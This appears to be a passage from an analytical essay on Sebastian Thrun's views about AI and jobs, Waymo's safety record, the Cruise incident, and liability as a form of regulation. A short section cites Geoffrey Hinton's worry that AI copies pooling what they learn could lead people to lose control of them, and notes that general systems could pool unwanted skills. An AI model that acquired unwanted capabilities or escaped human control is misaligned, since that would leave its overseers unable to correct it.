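Thrun expects AI to do for office work what machines did for farming. He told Görlach that almost all Europeans once worked in agriculture and that fewer than 2% do now. In 2021, he told Heuer that the people who would otherwise have been farmers became pilots, software engineers and dentists, and that people whose repetitive work AI takes over "will just find much better jobs". TechRadar noted in 2016 that he had promised to free 75% of office workers from mindless work but had not explained where they would go.

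His forecasts imply a very large change. At TED in 2017 he said that AI might make people 10 or 50 times as effective at repetitive work, and he estimated that 90% of his own job as a chief executive was repetitive. If a share s of a job is repetitive and AI makes that part k times as fast, the same output requires

(1 − s) + s/k

of the original hours. With s at 90%, this comes to 19% of the hours when k is 10 and about 12% when k is 50. One person could then do the work of five to eight. Employment in that job would hold up only if customers wanted five to eight times as much of the work, or if the people in it took on new tasks.

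In 2026 Thrun told Heuer that the world has an "infinite thirst" for software engineers and that the field will grow as programming becomes easier. Demand for food was more limited, which is one reason farming lost so many workers.

Researchers have measured productivity gains much smaller than Thrun's numbers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which is close to what Thrun's company Cresta sells. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

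Thrun also said that every software engineer in 2025 was already twice as good as when ChatGPT first appeared. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the research group METR (2025) tested whether AI made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to be careful with estimates like Thrun's.

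Early studies of AI's effect on employment have produced different results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly automates the work rather than assists the worker.

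Revelio Labs found in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. Thrun promised much better jobs, but so far, in the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

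Thrun told Heuer in 2026 that most human labour is repetitive and "will be automated in the next 10 years or so". He also said that AI rarely replaces people directly and more often works with them. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if AI takes over tasks and leaves people with the rest of their jobs. Companies may also hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, which would fit the American payroll data.

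But the claim then depends largely on the word "directly". Farm machinery did enhance the farmers who remained, but by Thrun's figures nearly all the others had to find different work. If AI automates most labour, the same could happen in many occupations at once, even if a machine rarely takes over a whole job in a single step. Farming also lost workers over generations, so many families made the change when children chose a different occupation from their parents. On Thrun's ten-year timetable, many people would have to change occupation mid-career.

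## Self-driving cars as Thrun's model for safety and regulation

Thrun knows self-driving cars better than any other use of AI, and his views on safety draw heavily on them. He thinks the cars can become safe faster than human drivers can because they share what they learn. He also thinks liability, a company's legal duty to pay for the harm it causes, is a good way to regulate them.

### Fleet learning

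When Google began its self-driving project, most experts doubted that such cars would ever be safe enough for public roads. Schmidt and Thrun credited the project's progress to a difference in how people and machines learn. People learn mostly from their own mistakes, so each new driver repeats errors others have already made. Self-driving cars that run the same software share what they learn, which is called fleet learning. When one car makes an error, Schmidt and Thrun wrote, "all of the self-driving cars learn from it", and new cars are "born" with the skills of earlier ones.

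The difference in experience is very large. Waymo equated 127 million miles with more than 150 human driving lifetimes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). That makes a lifetime about 850,000 miles. Waymo (2026) says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, or nearly five lifetimes. Suppose that some dangerous situation arises once in every 10 million miles on average:

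| | Miles | Expected encounters |
|---|---|---|
| One driver in a lifetime | 850,000 | 0.085 |
| The fleet in a week | 4 million | 0.4 |
| The fleet in a year | 208 million | about 21 |

A driver has about an 8% chance of ever encountering this situation and probably won't have practised for it, whereas the fleet encounters it every two or three weeks.

But an error by one car helps the others only after a person or a program notices it and Waymo finds a correction that works. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "critic" that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, so engineers can work on the hardest cases. The company tests its software in simulated traffic that reacts to what the car does. On the road, a separate safety system checks every path the car proposes and can block it.

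Cars that run the same software also share its faults. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, but that the cars kept entering construction zones. Fleet learning had not fixed this error after about six months.

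Shared faults matter because they can make many cars fail at once. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and the failures are independent, about ten cars fail each day, and the chance that all of them fail together is practically zero. If one shared fault causes every failure, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 cars fail together on one day in a hundred. Until that happens, a record of average performance can look equally good in both cases.

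Geoffrey Hinton cites the same sharing of knowledge as a reason to fear digital minds. In 2023 he told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. Copies of a neural network can each train on different data and then combine the changes to their internal settings, of which there may be billions. People have to pass on knowledge through language, which is far slower. Hinton concluded that digital systems could know much more than any person, and worried that people might lose control of them.

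Thrun and Hinton agree that copies of an AI system can pool what they learn. This is reassuring in Thrun's example because the cars learn only to drive and Waymo can test each new version before releasing it. But copies of a general AI system could pool skills of every kind, including ones nobody wanted them to have.

### Waymo's safety record

In the interview published in February 2026, Thrun told Heuer that Waymo had driven 100 million miles and "has never harmed a person". He also called its cars "measurably and clearly safer than human driving". There is good evidence that the cars are safer, but the claim that Waymo has never harmed anyone is wrong on any ordinary reading.

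On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers:

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82% fewer.

For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%. But 0.67 injury crashes per million miles still comes to about 180 crashes. At the same rate, the 100 million miles Thrun mentioned would include about 67.

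These figures cover every injury crash, whoever was at fault. Nearly half were front-to-rear collisions, and other drivers may have caused many of them. Thrun may have meant that Waymo had never been to blame for an injury, but the company does not publish findings of fault, so its data can't confirm this.

On 23 January 2026, ten days before the interview appeared, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, says the child ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo said a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, but The Robot Report noted this was hard to verify because the company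 had not released a video. Thrun seems to have given the interview in 2025, before the crash.

Waymo cars have also been involved in deaths. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes another crash, in which a motorcyclist died after colliding with a Waymo and being hit by a second car, which drove away. Neither account establishes that the Waymo caused the death. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so at the average human rate there would be only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare death rates.

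The comparison with human drivers depends on how Waymo builds its benchmark:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where its cars operate.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.
3. It counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Both drivers' miles are in the total too.
4. It raises the number of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.
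5. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others.

The correction in the fourth step favors Waymo, but without it the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated show an 82% reduction without any such correction. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles.

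Waymo's own researchers helped develop this method, so outside checks are valuable. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober, careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a different problem to Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from old miles may be weak evidence of how safe today's cars are.

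The benchmark also doesn't cover freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from them, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, lists the construction closure and a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other cities too.

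Other faults have led to recalls. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that one Waymo ignored a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. Waymo issued a recall and updated its software. An earlier recall, in May 2025, followed collisions with gates and chains. A recall can be a sign that fleet learning is working, since one update can correct every car, but only after the company has developed a fix.

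### Regulation and liability

Thrun has worried about early regulation for years. In 2017 he told Quartz that if colleagues like Elon Musk portrayed AI as a threat to humanity, regulators might slow American progress by acting before AI had "unfolded its full power". He added that AI "isn't" such a threat, a flatter denial than the one he gave at TED that year. Around 2020 he told Swiss Life that his greatest worry about AI was "rash regulation".

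Thrun accepts some regulation. In 2026 he told Heuer that it should come "when it's clear what the abuse is", and complained that Europe talks about risk when it should be launching a Manhattan Project for AI. He cited the rapid development of drones in Ukraine as an example of what light regulation can achieve. But Ukraine is at war and many of those drones are weapons, so its example is a poor guide to what a country at peace should allow.

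His case for liability is stronger. If a company has to pay when its car kills someone, it has a reason to find out whether the car is safe, and it knows the car better than any regulator does. In a simple model, the company takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × damages it would pay.

Thrun told Heuer that this ties a company's success to its actions.

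Regulation, as well as liability, contributed to Waymo's safety record. California requires permits for driverless cars, and a federal order requires companies to report the cars' crashes. Waymo's injury figures come from those reports, so the evidence that its cars are safer exists partly because of regulation.

Aviation fits his view even less well. In the Fridman interview, Thrun estimated that flying was a hundred times as safe per mile as driving, and praised the United States for methodically making it safe without stopping progress. But American regulators must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, rather than wait for a crash to reveal a problem.

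### The Cruise case

Thrun said that Waymo, Tesla and General Motors' self-driving company Cruise are "liable if they kill people". By then General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

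Cruise staff met regulators the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. The California DMV said it saw video only up to the car's first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video in some meetings but had internet trouble, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

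The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi programme when it ended it in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it in a competitive market.

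Thrun could cite Cruise as support for his view, because the company behaved badly and lost its business. He could also cite Uber, where a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which effectively ended the company's self-driving programme, according to McGraw Hill.

But liability was a small part of Cruise's losses. According to news reports, it settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid a $1.5 million federal penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports. Losing its permits did far more damage, because it could not run a driverless service without them. Liability also depends on people finding out what happened, and Cruise, which knew the most, did not tell regulators everything.

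### Whether the model carries over to existential risk

Liability works for car crashes because a crash harms a limited number of people, investigators can usually trace its cause, and a court can make the company pay. These conditions are less likely to hold as the possible harm grows.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost to society. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion in expected liability. Liability therefore gives the company no financial reason to spend the $2 billion. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. If the disaster were human extinction, liability would provide no incentive at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

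Harm from AI may also be hard to trace. A self-driving car records what happens around it, and investigators know which company built it. If criminals used a freely downloadable AI model to help make a biological weapon, a court might struggle to decide how much the developer had contributed, even if it knew which model they used.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer should be liable for extra damages for the risk it took. He also proposed compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for some of the danger in advance. These measures would extend Thrun's approach to larger risks, but the extra damages only work if a smaller harm comes before the catastrophe. The measures also require legislators or courts to act before the full harm occurs, which is the kind of early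 action Thrun distrusts.

Trial and error has a similar limit. In the Fridman interview, Thrun compared innovation to an anthill. If the ants debate the best route and all go the same way, they may waste the day, but if they spread out, one will find food and the rest can follow. This is a good argument for having many companies try different designs, but it assumes that an ant that goes the wrong way harms only itself. If one ant's mistake could destroy the anthill, sending ants in more directions would make such a mistake more likely.

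The best reply on Thrun's behalf is that caution also leads to deaths. He told Heuer that people saved by safer cars "will obviously never find out", so they never campaign for faster approval. Waymo (2026) estimates that its fleet prevents about thirteen injury crashes a week. At that rate, pausing the fleet for a year would lead to nearly 700 more. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

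The same reasoning can be applied to AI as a whole. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Suppose, very generously, that a year's delay in AI meant a year's delay in ending all of those deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would cost as many lives as it saved, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by

1.2 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.015%, or about 1 in 7,000.

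If a year's delay reduced the risk by less than this, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, such as new medicines, which would raise the threshold, and everyone who might live in the future, which would lower it enormously. Thrun calls runaway AI remote, but most people would also call a risk of 1 in 1,000 remote, and that is well above the threshold. To settle the matter, he would need to say how likely he thinks runaway AI is and how much a delay would reduce the risk.

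Governments also don't have to slow every kind of AI equally. They could require safety tests for the most capable general systems while letting robotaxis expand based on their crash data. Slowing general AI could still hold back self-driving cars somewhat, because Waymo uses models that combine vision and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic, and progress in general AI may improve those models. But most of the lives Thrun wants to save on the roads depend on cars that companies are already building.
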